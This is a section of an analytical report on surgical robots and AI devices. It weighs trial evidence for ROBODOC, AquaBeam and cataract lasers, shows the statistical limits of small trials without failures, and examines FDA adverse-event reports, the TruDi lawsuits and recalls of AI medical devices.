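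Kidney tumours are a better case for adapting during the operation, because the scan taken beforehand stops matching the kidney as soon as the cutting begins. The aim is to remove the tumour with a layer of healthy tissue around it. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich, Krieger and colleagues (2026) built a robot that updates its picture of the kidney throughout. A camera measures the visible surface, and a neural network trained in simulation for that particular kidney estimates where the tumour and surrounding tissue lie beneath it. The software plans the next cuts and a human approves them. One arm pulls the tissue back with a suction gripper while the other cuts.

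The robot removed eight tumours from eight hydrogel kidneys modelled on patients' scans. It made 77 cuts and never cut into a tumour. The team aimed for 6 mm of healthy tissue around each tumour, and the robot missed that target by 1.6 mm on average. But hydrogel doesn't bleed, and the test left out the rest of the operation, including clamping the blood supply and repairing the kidney.

Kilmer and colleagues point out that a surgeon can see a bad stitch or clip, but may not know about a cut into a tumour until the pathology results arrive hours or days later. By then, cancer cells may have spread. A surgeon supervising a robot can therefore approve a bad plan, or closely watch a bad cut, and still have no reason to intervene. For this kind of operation, the robot's accuracy has to be established beforehand, because supervision can't make up for inaccuracy.

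Eye surgery offers the clearest example of a robot operating more precisely than surgeons. In a 2026 study described in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's newsletter, Bian and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested a robot that gives injections beneath the retina and into its blood vessels. It succeeded every time in artificial eyes, eyes removed from pigs and the eyes of living animals. Its average positioning error was 80% smaller than that of surgeons working by hand and 55% smaller than that of surgeons teleoperating a robot.

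Those two percentages also imply that teleoperation alone cut the surgeons' error by about 56%, and that letting the robot do the injection itself roughly halved what remained. Most of the gain therefore came from the steady mechanical arm, which a surgeon can use without giving up control. The bowel-sewing results follow the same pattern. Needle corrections per stitch fell from 1.03 by hand to 0.44 with da Vinci and 0.17 with STAR, although STAR also used a special sewing tool. A fair test of autonomy would compare the robot with a surgeon using a good teleoperated robot, because comparing it with a surgeon working by hand makes autonomy look better than it is.

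### How much eight out of eight can show

The gallbladder robot succeeded in all eight of its operations, but a fairly unreliable robot could do the same. If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of operations, and one operation doesn't affect the next, its chance of completing *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the data rule out a failure rate only if it would produce a run this good less than 5% of the time. For eight operations, (1 − *p*)⁸ falls to 5% when *p* is 31%, so the data can't rule out that the robot fails in almost one operation in three.

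The same calculation, adjusted where a trial included failures, gives the limits below.

| Trial | Task | Successes | Highest failure rate the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Clipping and cutting the duct and artery | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Kilmer and colleagues | Removing a kidney tumour | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* | Gripping bowel and pulling it aside | 17 of 20 | 34% |
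| Yee and colleagues | Removing the appendix | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Yee and colleagues, leaving out the failed handoff | Removing the appendix | 3 of 3 | 63% |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, on Toumai | Clipping and cutting the bile duct | 1 of 1 | 95% |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rates may be much lower. But the table shows that a short record without failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate. The upper limit after no failures in eight attempts is only slightly lower than the limit after three failures in 20.

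Kilmer and colleagues report that when surgeons remove part of a kidney in real operations, they leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue about 5.5% of the time. A surgeon with that record would have a 64% chance of matching the kidney result of eight clean removals in a row. The robot would need 53 in a row, all on real kidneys, to rule out a rate as high as the surgeons'.

Testing for rare injuries takes many more operations. The surgeon in the earlier example injured the bile duct in three of every thousand gallbladder removals, a rate invented for illustration. To rule out a rate above 0.3%, the robot would need to complete about 1,000 operations without a single injury. The number needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so if surgeons actually injure the duct half as often, the robot would need about 2,000.

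Even a robot with a true injury rate of 0.1%, a third of the surgeon's, would have only a 37% chance of passing this test by completing 1,000 operations without an injury. With one injury, it would need about 1,600 operations in total to reach the same level of confidence. A trial that randomly assigned patients to this robot or this surgeon would need nearly 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Proving that a robot is safer than the surgeon supervising it could therefore take years.

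The calculation also assumes that future operations resemble the ones in the trial. Researchers could probably test a robot on 1,000 gallbladders from dead pigs, given that Kim and colleagues used more than 30 for training alone. This would be worth doing because it would expose common faults cheaply, but it would not show how the robot handles bleeding or a badly inflamed human gallbladder. Patients vary a great deal. In the operations that *Quantifying surgical complexity* analysed, the first dissection took an average of 14 minutes, with a standard deviation of almost ten minutes.

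Developers can learn faster by counting how often a surgeon has to take over, because takeovers are probably far more common than injuries. Sixty operations without a takeover would rule out a takeover rate above 5%. Saeidi and colleagues already report a similar measure for each stitch, which is more informative than their statement that the joins were as good as a surgeon's. However, any mistake that the supervising surgeon doesn't notice would be counted as a success.

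## Results in patients from robots that carry out a surgeon's plan

Surgeons first used a robot to cut bone in patients in 1992, when ROBODOC prepared a thigh bone for an artificial hip. ROBODOC and similar machines follow a plan that the surgeon has approved. Researchers have compared several of them with surgeons in randomised trials, some with more than ten years of follow-up, but no robot with a learned policy has a comparable record.

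In most of these trials the robot was more accurate or faster than the surgeon, but patients did about equally well either way. The clearest benefit came from a waterjet robot for the prostate, which left more men able to ejaculate. In a hip trial, new joints dislocated almost five times as often after robotic surgery, the clearest harm in any of the trials.

| Machine | What the surgeon approves | What keeps the machine aligned | What stops the cutting |
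|---|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC and TSolution One | The implant's size and position, on a model made from a CT scan | A rigid connection between the bone and the robot | The surgeon's override button, or the robot's own safety halt |
| AquaBeam | A map of the tissue to remove, drawn on an ultrasound image | An anchored arm that holds the probe | The surgeon releases a foot pedal |
| Cataract laser | The position and size of the cuts, on a scan of the eye | A suction ring on the eye | The surgeon releases a foot pedal, or the suction fails |

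### Hips: straighter implants, more dislocations

An artificial hip has a stem that fits inside the thigh bone. A surgeon working by hand makes room for it by hammering in a series of rasps. With ROBODOC, the surgeon chooses a stem and positions it in a 3D model of the bone. The system then matches the model to the real bone, a step called registration, and the robot mills a cavity in the stem's shape. Engineers hoped that a closer fit would help bone grow into the implant, so that fewer stems would fail and fewer patients would have thigh pain.

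In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 74 patients at a German hospital to ROBODOC and 80 to surgery by hand. The system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), and the surgeon finished those by hand.

| | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | 107 min | 82 min |
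| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average angle between stem and bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients with a dislocation | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Further surgery for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot placed the stem more accurately and left the legs closer to equal length. Patients treated with the robot also scored better on one measure of hip function at six months and on two measures at a year. At two years the scores did not differ.

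The extra dislocations probably came from muscle damage, as Honl and colleagues believe. In every operation to correct a hip replaced using the robot, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. The robot had cut the bone as planned, but the plan for shaping the bone did not protect the surrounding muscle. German patients later sued over their ROBODOC operations.

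Dislocations were more common in the robot group even after allowing for a flaw in the trial. Honl and colleagues left the 13 abandoned operations out of that group when they counted dislocations. Even if none of those 13 patients had a dislocation, the rate for everyone assigned to the robot would be 15%, about four times the rate after surgery by hand.

Other trials had more favourable results for the robot. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip* (Ruangsomboon, Ruangsomboon et al., 2024) combined eight reports of randomised trials, seven of them on ROBODOC. Patients' ratings of their pain, walking and daily function were practically the same one to five years after robotic and conventional operations. Major complications were 22% less common with a robot, but this estimate was uncertain, with a range from 78% less common to almost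 three times as common. Robotic operations took 41 minutes longer on average.

When Ruangsomboon and colleagues excluded the trials they judged most prone to bias, including the German one, the estimate improved to 45% fewer major complications with the robot, though chance could still explain the difference. They judged the German trial prone to bias because so many robot patients were missing from its results. Those missing patients can't account for the dislocations, so excluding the trial probably makes the robot look safer than it is. A difference in technique may better explain the dislocations, because the German surgeons reached the hip from the front and side, while surgeons in most of the other trials went in from behind and so disturbed different muscles.

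The combined trials also found that robots left patients' legs 4 mm closer to equal in length on average. Ruangsomboon and colleagues consider this too small to matter because they count only differences of at least 1 cm. But the average may hide a benefit for some patients. In the German trial, the average difference in leg length among patients operated on by hand was already close to 1 cm and varied widely, so a fair number of them must have been above 1 cm, while hardly any of the robot's patients can have been.

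Part of that benefit may come from the planning. Honl and colleagues credit the robot with advantages in both planning and accuracy, but they compared a whole robotic procedure with ordinary surgery, so their results don't show how much each contributed. A surgeon operating by hand with the same 3D plan and a good way to measure leg length might have done nearly as well.

Some of ROBODOC's other benefits come from milling the bone instead of hammering it. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review, describes a trial in which the thigh bones of five patients cracked during hand rasping, significantly more than with the robot. *Evidence for robots* reports that in another trial, of 71 patients, severe embolic events (debris from the bone entering the bloodstream) were less common with ROBODOC. But a surgeon who held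 a powered mill inside limits set by a robot, much as surgeons hold Mako's cutting tool, might avoid the same injuries without giving up control.

In the German trial, ROBODOC did better than surgeons on X-rays but worse in the patients' records, which took two years of follow-up to complete. A surgeon who judged the robot by the X-rays would have seen no reason to override it. The trial is a warning for anyone who wants surgeons to defer to a robot with a better record.

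Accuracy also helps only if surgeons know where the implant should go. In the August 2026 *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, 93% of delegates agreed that robotic hip replacement does not significantly reduce dislocation. The experts accept that robots may place implants more precisely, but point out that nobody has defined the safe position for each patient.

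### Knees: thirteen years later, no difference

ROBODOC's maker renamed it TSolution One in 2014. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons in Singapore use it to replace knees. The surgeon first spends 15 to 20 minutes performing a virtual operation on the patient's CT scan. In the operating room, the team secures the leg in a holder and pins both bones rigidly to the robot, and the surgeon marks a series of points on each bone for registration.

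The surgeon can stop the milling with an override button. *Advanced surgical tool*, a review of surgical robots, describes a movement protection program that also halts the robot and sounds an alarm. The robot can't tell a tendon from bone, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the robot in time. This is more demanding than watching a machine follow an approved path.

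The surgeon supervises alongside an employee of the robot's manufacturer. Liow and colleagues report that this employee must be in the room to control the robot, give technical help and correct errors. A lawsuit that treated the surgeon as the sole operator would therefore overlook the employee.

The largest trial of ROBODOC knees found no benefit to patients. Kim, Yoon and Park (2020), in *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship*, randomly assigned 1,406 patients to the robot or to ordinary surgery and followed 96% of them for an average of 13 years. The two groups had nearly identical scores for knee function, pain and activity, and complications were equally common. In each group, 98% of the implants were still in place without loosening after 15 years. Because the robotic operations took longer and cost more, Kim, Yoon and Park could not recommend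 widespread use.

This may be weaker evidence about the value of precision than it seems, because the robot added very little precision. Kim, Yoon and Park (2021) explain in *Erratum*, a published correction, that the robot slightly reduced the proportion of legs that were up to 3° out of line. It made no difference to the proportion that were more than 3° out, which is the usual definition of a poorly aligned knee. One surgeon did all the operations, nearly 2,000 knees in six years, and probably left the robot little to improve. The trial therefore doesn't test the claim that robots would bring less skilled surgeons up to an expert's standard.

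Smaller trials found larger gains in accuracy. In the Singapore group's trial, no robotic knee was more than 3° out of line, compared with 19% of knees done by hand. Patients in the robotic group also reported better general health and vitality after two years, but not significantly better knee function. With about 30 patients in each group and many measures, a few differences could easily arise by chance. *Computer and robotic*, a review of long-term studies, found only one study that reported better implant survival with a robot, and that study covered just 71 robotic knees and 42 others.

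Soft tissue injuries have also occurred in robotic knee replacements. Nogalo, Meena and colleagues (2022), in *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, found that accidental injuries were more common with robots that do the milling themselves than with robots that the surgeon guides by hand. In one trial with 32 robotic knees, one patient's patellar tendon tore, another's kneecap dislocated and a third had a nerve injury. The review draws on small studies of different designs, but the pattern is what we would expect from a machine that can't recognise a tendon.

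Several countries have phased out ROBODOC, according to Ruangsomboon and colleagues, but surgeons still use robots that mill bone by themselves. *Gap Balancing Technique With Functional Alignment in Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Rajashekhar, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports 624 knee replacements with a newer one, CUVIS Joint, between November 2023 and April 2024. TSolution One's maker has had more success lately with TMINI, a robotic tool that the surgeon holds. Surgeons have now used TMINI for 5,000 knee replacements, four-fifths of them within a single year, according to ORTHOWORLD's *THINK Surgical Marks New Procedure Milestone with TMINI* (2026).

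### How often surgeons had to finish by hand

Surgeons have abandoned bone-milling robots far more often than a mature product would suggest.

| Operations | Robotic operations attempted | Finished by hand |
|---|---|---|
| German hip trial, ROBODOC | 74 | 13 (18%) |
| First ROBODOC knees, Frankfurt | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Korean study of ROBODOC knees | 100 | 22 (22%) |
| Singapore knee trial, ROBODOC | 31 | 3 (10%) |
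| German study of CASPAR, a similar knee robot | 70 | 1 (1%) |

The Frankfurt figures come from *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*, and Nogalo and colleagues collected those from Korea, Singapore and the CASPAR study. In the Korean study, surgeons abandoned the robot in 22 cases: two during planning, five after the patient was anaesthetised, five after exposing the joint and ten after milling had begun. Twenty of the 22 patients were therefore already under anaesthesia.

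The causes were mostly mundane. In Singapore, one robot had a motor fault, and in two operations the shin bone lay outside the robot's reach. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* describes ten abandoned operations on patients with joints badly damaged by haemophilia. In six, the bones were so deformed that the surgeon couldn't find the points needed for registration. In the other four, the patellar tendon got in the way of the cutter. Granados and colleagues expect surgeons to remain necessary for unusual patients like these, and the robot failed on them even though a surgeon had made the plan.

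Finishing by hand usually worked, but one of the Singapore patients ended up with the shin part of the implant too far to one side after the surgeon abandoned the robot, and needed another operation 20 months later. A fair comparison has to include such patients in the robot group's results. If researchers move them to the hand-operated group or drop them, as in the German trial, the robot looks safer than it is.

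These conversions weaken the case for using robots where there is no surgeon. Even at the Frankfurt rate, one patient in 20 would be left with an unfinished knee replacement. A hospital could transfer patients if the robot failed before the first incision, but not if it had already begun to mill the bone. A robot meant to work without a surgeon would need to fail much less often than these did, or leave the patient fit for transfer.

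### Prostates: cutting with a jet of water

An enlarged prostate can squeeze the urethra, the tube that drains the bladder. In the standard operation, transurethral resection, a surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and shaves away the excess tissue with an electrically heated loop. The AquaBeam robot removes the tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* describes how the surgeon inserts the jet and an ultrasound probe, anchors the robot's arm and marks on the ultrasound image what to remove. The robot then moves the jet back and forth and from side to side, following those marks. The unheated water can't seal blood vessels, so the surgeon stops any bleeding afterwards with an electric current or an inflated balloon.

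The WATER trial compared AquaBeam with standard resection in 181 men. *WATER versus WATER II 2-Year Update* reports that 17 hospitals enrolled men aged 45 to 80 with moderate to severe symptoms and prostates of 30 to 80 cubic centimetres. The trial was double-blind in the sense that neither the men nor the staff who assessed them knew which operation each man had received, although the surgeons had to know. Blinding the men is an important strength, because a patient who knows that a robot treated him may report better results for that reason alone.

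| | AquaBeam | Standard resection |
|---|---|---|
| Men treated | 116 | 65 |
| Time spent cutting | 4 min | 27 min |
| Total operating time | 33 min | 36 min |
| Improvement in symptom score after two years | 14.7 points | 14.9 points |
| Improvement in symptom score after five years | 15.1 points | 13.2 points |
| Lost the ability to ejaculate | 10% | 36% |
| Treated again within three years | 4.3% | 1.5% |
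| Needed further prostate treatment within five years | 6% | 12.3% |

The figures for operating time, ejaculation and retreatment within three years come from *Treatment Algorithm for Management of Benign Prostatic Obstruction*, and the rest of the results from *A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation in Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Care*. Both operations improved the symptom score, which runs from 0 to 35, by large and similar amounts. Urine flow also improved in both groups.

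Men would notice the difference in ejaculation. It also affected the trial's main measure of complications, which counted a lasting loss of ejaculation as a complication. By that measure, 26% of the AquaBeam group had a complication, compared with 42% of the resection group. Serious bleeding was rare, and one of the 116 AquaBeam patients needed a transfusion.

The two retreatment results seem to contradict each other, with AquaBeam worse at three years and better at five. They may not count the same treatments. The percentages represent five men retreated after AquaBeam and one after the other operation at three years, and seven and eight at five years. With so few retreatments, chance could easily produce either difference, so the trial doesn't show which operation lasts longer.

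The robot cut almost seven times faster than the surgeons, but the whole operation was only three minutes shorter because setting up, mapping and controlling bleeding took up most of the time saved. All the cutting happens within about four minutes, so the supervising surgeon has less time to notice that the map is wrong and influences the result mostly before the jet starts.

The robot's precision may not be what preserved ejaculation, because the trial changed several things at once. Surgeons using AquaBeam could draw the outline on an ultrasound map to spare the tissue around the ejaculatory ducts. The jet doesn't burn nearby tissue as a heated loop can, and a robot followed the outline instead of a surgeon's hand. To isolate the robot's contribution, researchers would have to compare it with surgeons steering the same jet by hand along the same map. Without such a trial, the map and the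 lack of heat are at least as plausible an explanation as the robot's steadiness.

A follow-up trial, WATER II, treated 101 men with prostates of 80 to 150 cubic centimetres. According to *WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update*, their symptom scores fell from 23.2 to 6.8 over five years, almost the same improvement as in men with smaller prostates. This suggests the robot works well on larger prostates. But the trial had no comparison group, and *Aquablation therapy in large prostates (80–150 cc) for lower urinary tract symptoms* reports that the device's manufacturer sponsored it.

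### Cataracts: a fairer test of precision

Cataract surgery replaces the eye's cloudy lens with an artificial one. Surgeons normally make the incisions by hand, tear a round opening in the thin capsule that holds the lens, and break up the lens with ultrasound. A femtosecond laser, which fires extremely short pulses of light, can make the incisions, cut the opening in the capsule, and divide the lens. The surgeon checks the planned cuts on a scan of the eye before starting the laser, then removes the pieces and inserts the new lens by hand.

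The French FEMCAT trial, which Schweitzer and colleagues published in 2020, tested whether the laser's more precise cuts improved patients' results. The researchers analysed 1,389 eyes in 870 patients at five university hospitals. Patients assigned to ordinary surgery had a sham laser procedure first, so they couldn't tell which treatment they had received.

An operation counted as a success only if, after three months, the patient had had no severe complication, saw normally with any glasses they needed, had a focusing error of no more than 0.75 dioptres, and had almost no change in astigmatism. Operations succeeded in 41.1% of eyes in the laser group and 43.6% in the ordinary group. The difference could be due to chance, but any advantage for the laser is unlikely to exceed about three percentage points. The laser also cost more.

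FEMCAT comes closer than the hip or prostate trials to isolating the effect of a machine's precision, because surgeons completed the operation in much the same way in both groups. The test is still imperfect, since a laser cuts differently from a blade. The result makes sense if the hand-made cuts were already good enough. A patient's focus after surgery depends heavily on the power of the artificial lens, which the surgeon chooses from measurements taken before the operation, and a rounder opening in the capsule can't correct for a lens of the wrong power.

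### What a fixed plan leaves untested

A surgeon decided what each of these machines would cut, marking the bone, prostate tissue or lens in advance, and the machine only had to reach the right place. ROBODOC's accuracy in following a milling path therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a learned policy would clip the wrong duct.

The operations also suited a fixed plan because pins held the bone still, suction held the eye still, and the surgeon mapped the prostate minutes before the jet started. Good results on a leg that is held still are weak evidence that a robot could safely keep revising its plan as a gallbladder moves.

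The failures of preprogrammed mills are also an imperfect guide to how learned policies would fail. A learned policy that uses a camera might recognise muscles and tendons and steer around them, or stop. It might also misidentify a tendon that looks unlike those in its training data, an error a preprogrammed mill can't make because it doesn't try to identify tissue.

A learned policy would also be harder to study over the long term. Kim, Yoon and Park's patients had their operations between 2002 and 2008, and the results were still informative in 2020 because surgeons were still using robots that milled bone to a fixed plan in much the same way. The maker of a learned robot might retrain it several times a year. By the end of a 13-year trial, hospitals would have stopped using the version tested, and regulators would have to decide how far its results applied to the current one.

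## What adverse-event reports show

Most trials of robots that follow a surgeon's plan had a few hundred patients or fewer, so they could easily miss a failure that happens once in several thousand operations. Adverse-event reports are more likely to reveal such a failure because they can come from any hospital that uses the device. In the United States, these reports go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database.

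The reports can show how surgical robots fail, but not how often. They also rarely show whether the surgeon or the robot was in control. Most published analyses cover robots that the surgeon moves, and studies of reports on robots at level 2 or 3 are hard to find.

### How a report reaches MAUDE

Makers and hospitals have different duties under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Surgeons and patients can also report problems themselves, but don't have to.

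| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA within 30 days if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone |
| Hospital | Tells the FDA and the maker within 10 working days | Tells the maker within 10 working days, or the FDA if it doesn't know the maker | No duty to report |

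If a robot clipped a patient's main bile duct, the hospital would have to report the injury to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would have to report it to the FDA. But they would do so only if someone suspected the robot. A surgeon who attributes the injury to unusual anatomy may see no reason to report it.

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has to verify that the device caused the harm, and the database doesn't record how often hospitals used the device. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, but these include duplicates. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, a single event produces four records if the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all submit reports.

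### Broken instruments and system errors

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015), the largest study of reports on surgical robots, covers 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, when nearly all robotic surgery was teleoperated. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.74 million robotic operations from 2007 to 2013, so very few operations led to a report. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports.

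The team used software to extract details from the written descriptions, then checked the results by hand. The table shows the main kinds of malfunction, some of which overlap. "Converted" means the surgeon finished the operation without the robot.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
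| Electrical sparks, charring or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moved, switched on or failed to respond unexpectedly | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

System errors and video problems made up 7% of reports but contributed to 59% of conversions. They seldom injured anyone, probably because a surgeon was there to finish the operation. A more skilful learned policy wouldn't prevent these faults, because it would depend on the same cameras and motors.

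Death reports were much less informative, and most contained little or no information about the cause. Reporters attributed about a third of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to operator mistakes.

Nearly half of the 14 years' reports arrived in 2013. Intuitive, the maker of da Vinci, had changed its reporting practice in 2012, mainly for broken instrument cables, and the FDA and the press had drawn attention to the robot's safety. The increase doesn't mean that the robots became more dangerous. When Alemzadeh and colleagues counted injuries and deaths by the date of the operation instead of the date of the report, the rate stayed roughly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

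Even that rate is a lower bound on harm to patients. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a complication rate of 7.8% for robotic prostate removal, almost a hundred times higher. Many of those complications are minor or unrelated to the robot, but the gap shows how few of the problems in robotic surgery are reported to MAUDE.

There were 52 reported deaths per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 6 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Patients having heart surgery are more likely to die whatever instruments the surgeon uses, so the difference is weak evidence about the robot's safety. An autonomous robot could likewise look dangerous or safe depending on whether a hospital gave it the hardest cases or only easy ones.

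*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer set of 4,568 da Vinci reports from 2013 to 2023. Patients were harmed in 2,084 of them, or 46%, whereas 14% of the reports in the older study recorded an injury or death. This difference does not show that da Vinci has become more harmful. Li and colleagues collected the reports to train a program to sort them, not to measure safety, and their set must be incomplete, because Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports on surgical robots in 2013 alone. In one example of harm from the newer set, a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, which killed the patient.

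Keenan and colleagues still base their overall estimates on the 2000–2013 figures, but they convert them incorrectly. They report about 8.3 injuries and deaths per 1,000 hours of robotic surgery. At their assumed 2.5 hours per operation, 83 per 100,000 operations is about 0.33 per 1,000 hours, so their figure is 25 times too high. Judging a new robot against it would set far too lenient a standard.

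### Wrong cuts and silent errors in joint replacement

Reports on orthopaedic robots are more relevant to autonomy, because many of these robots limit or position the surgeon's cuts. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) covers 521 MAUDE reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, which describe 546 events. Of these events, 304 (56%) were hardware failures, most often a broken handle or platform used to hammer the socket into place.

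Software failures accounted for only 52 events, but for 32 of the 75 that made surgeons abandon the robot. The most common software problem was that the system couldn't match its model to the patient's bone. In 18 events the cutting tool went outside the boundary that the robot was supposed to enforce, and in 12 the robot moved unexpectedly. Surgeons stopped using the robot after eight of those movements.

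In about 13% of the reports, surgeons abandoned the robot. This figure can't be compared with the 18% of operations that surgeons finished by hand in the German ROBODOC trial, because nobody files a report for an uneventful operation. Graefe and colleagues explain the difference between robots that cut by themselves and robots that guide the surgeon, but they don't count the two separately, so their results can't show whether either kind is safer.

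An Australian study shows why reading the written descriptions matters. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) examined 140 reports on joint replacement systems filed up to December 2025. Nine of the 45 reports on Mako described cuts beyond the planned limits, typically 1.5 to 3 mm too deep, even though the robot's boundary was active. In 27 of the 46 reports on another robot, ROSA, the bone removed differed from the plan. In one case, the plan was to remove 9.5 mm, but the surgeon measured 13 mm.

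In eight of 15 reports on an older navigation system, the screen showed a result that didn't match the patient's anatomy and gave no error message. A supervising surgeon who relies on the same navigation data as the robot has little chance of catching such an error. Supervision works better if the surgeon has an independent check, such as measuring the piece of bone the robot removed.

Eleven more reports concerned one fault in the NAVIO and Cori systems. Their software should have warned surgeons when a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, which can lead to a fracture, but the warning didn't appear. The reports listed this fault under four different codes, including "Mechanical Failure", so an analyst who counted codes would have missed the pattern. In the only report of a consequence for the patient, the surgeon cut too deeply and smoothed the cut by hand.

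Industry filed 137 of the 140 Australian reports. Reporting became compulsory for Australian hospitals in March 2026, so the number of reports will probably rise even if the robots' safety doesn't change. The study could not calculate event rates because it found too little information on how often surgeons use each robot. The same problem affects a US analysis described in *Use of the VELYS Robotic‐Assisted Solution in knee arthroplasty*, in which one knee robot accounted for 159 of 839 reported events. That figure means little without the robot's share of operations.

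### TruDi before and after machine learning

The best-known reports about AI in surgery concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head but does not perform surgery itself. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Acclarent, the software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

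A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found eight reports about TruDi from its roughly three years on the market without AI, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has received at least 100 since AI was added. They describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of those reports allege that TruDi misinformed the surgeon about where the instruments were. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

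Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. In June 2022, a surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. According to her lawsuit, TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain.

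Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon in May 2023. She alleges in her lawsuit that a carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke that day. She also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", ignored the surgeon's warning about unresolved problems and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. The surgeon was a paid consultant to Acclarent. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

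Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. Integra also says no credible evidence connects the device or its AI to any injury.

Integra is right about what a report can prove, but the increase still needs explaining. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. The rate of reports per procedure would be unchanged if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, but would have more than quadrupled if they used it only twice as often. Reuters gives no figures for use, so a reader can't tell which is closer to the truth.

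A fair comparison would start with the number of TruDi operations before and after the change, broken down by type of operation and the surgeons' experience with the system. Investigators would need to remove duplicate reports and check whether the makers had begun to report more kinds of event. They should also look at reports on similar navigation systems without AI over the same years. If those reports rose just as fast, the likely cause would be better reporting or wider use, not machine learning.

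Investigators would also have to find out which part of TruDi failed. Most of the injury reports involve alleged errors in the position of the instruments, but the AI that Acclarent described identifies anatomy and plots a path. If a separate part of the system tracks the instruments, machine learning may not have contributed to those errors. To find out, investigators would need the software version, a record of which features were on, and a comparison of the instrument's position on the screen with its real position.

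Surgeons using TruDi held the instruments themselves, so the case isn't evidence of how autonomous robots perform. It is relevant because a robot would depend on the same kind of position estimate. If the estimate were wrong, the robot could cut in the wrong place while the supervising surgeon's screen showed it in the right place.

The rest of the FDA's reports on AI devices are no clearer about cause. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of AI products, and only 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern a loose cable or a broken sensor, or whoever filed them may not have known that the software was at fault.

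### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than an adverse-event report, because it means the maker has acted to correct or remove the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. It linked 60 of the devices to 182 recalls, 109 of which were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. It counted a recall once for every device it covered, so there were fewer than 182 separate faults.

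Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices that the FDA cleared by comparison with a predicate. The 43% is a share of recalls; about 3% of AI devices had a recall in their first year. The comparison with other devices may exaggerate how early AI devices fail, because many had been on sale for only a few years, and a device that has been on sale for two years can't yet have had a recall in its fifth.

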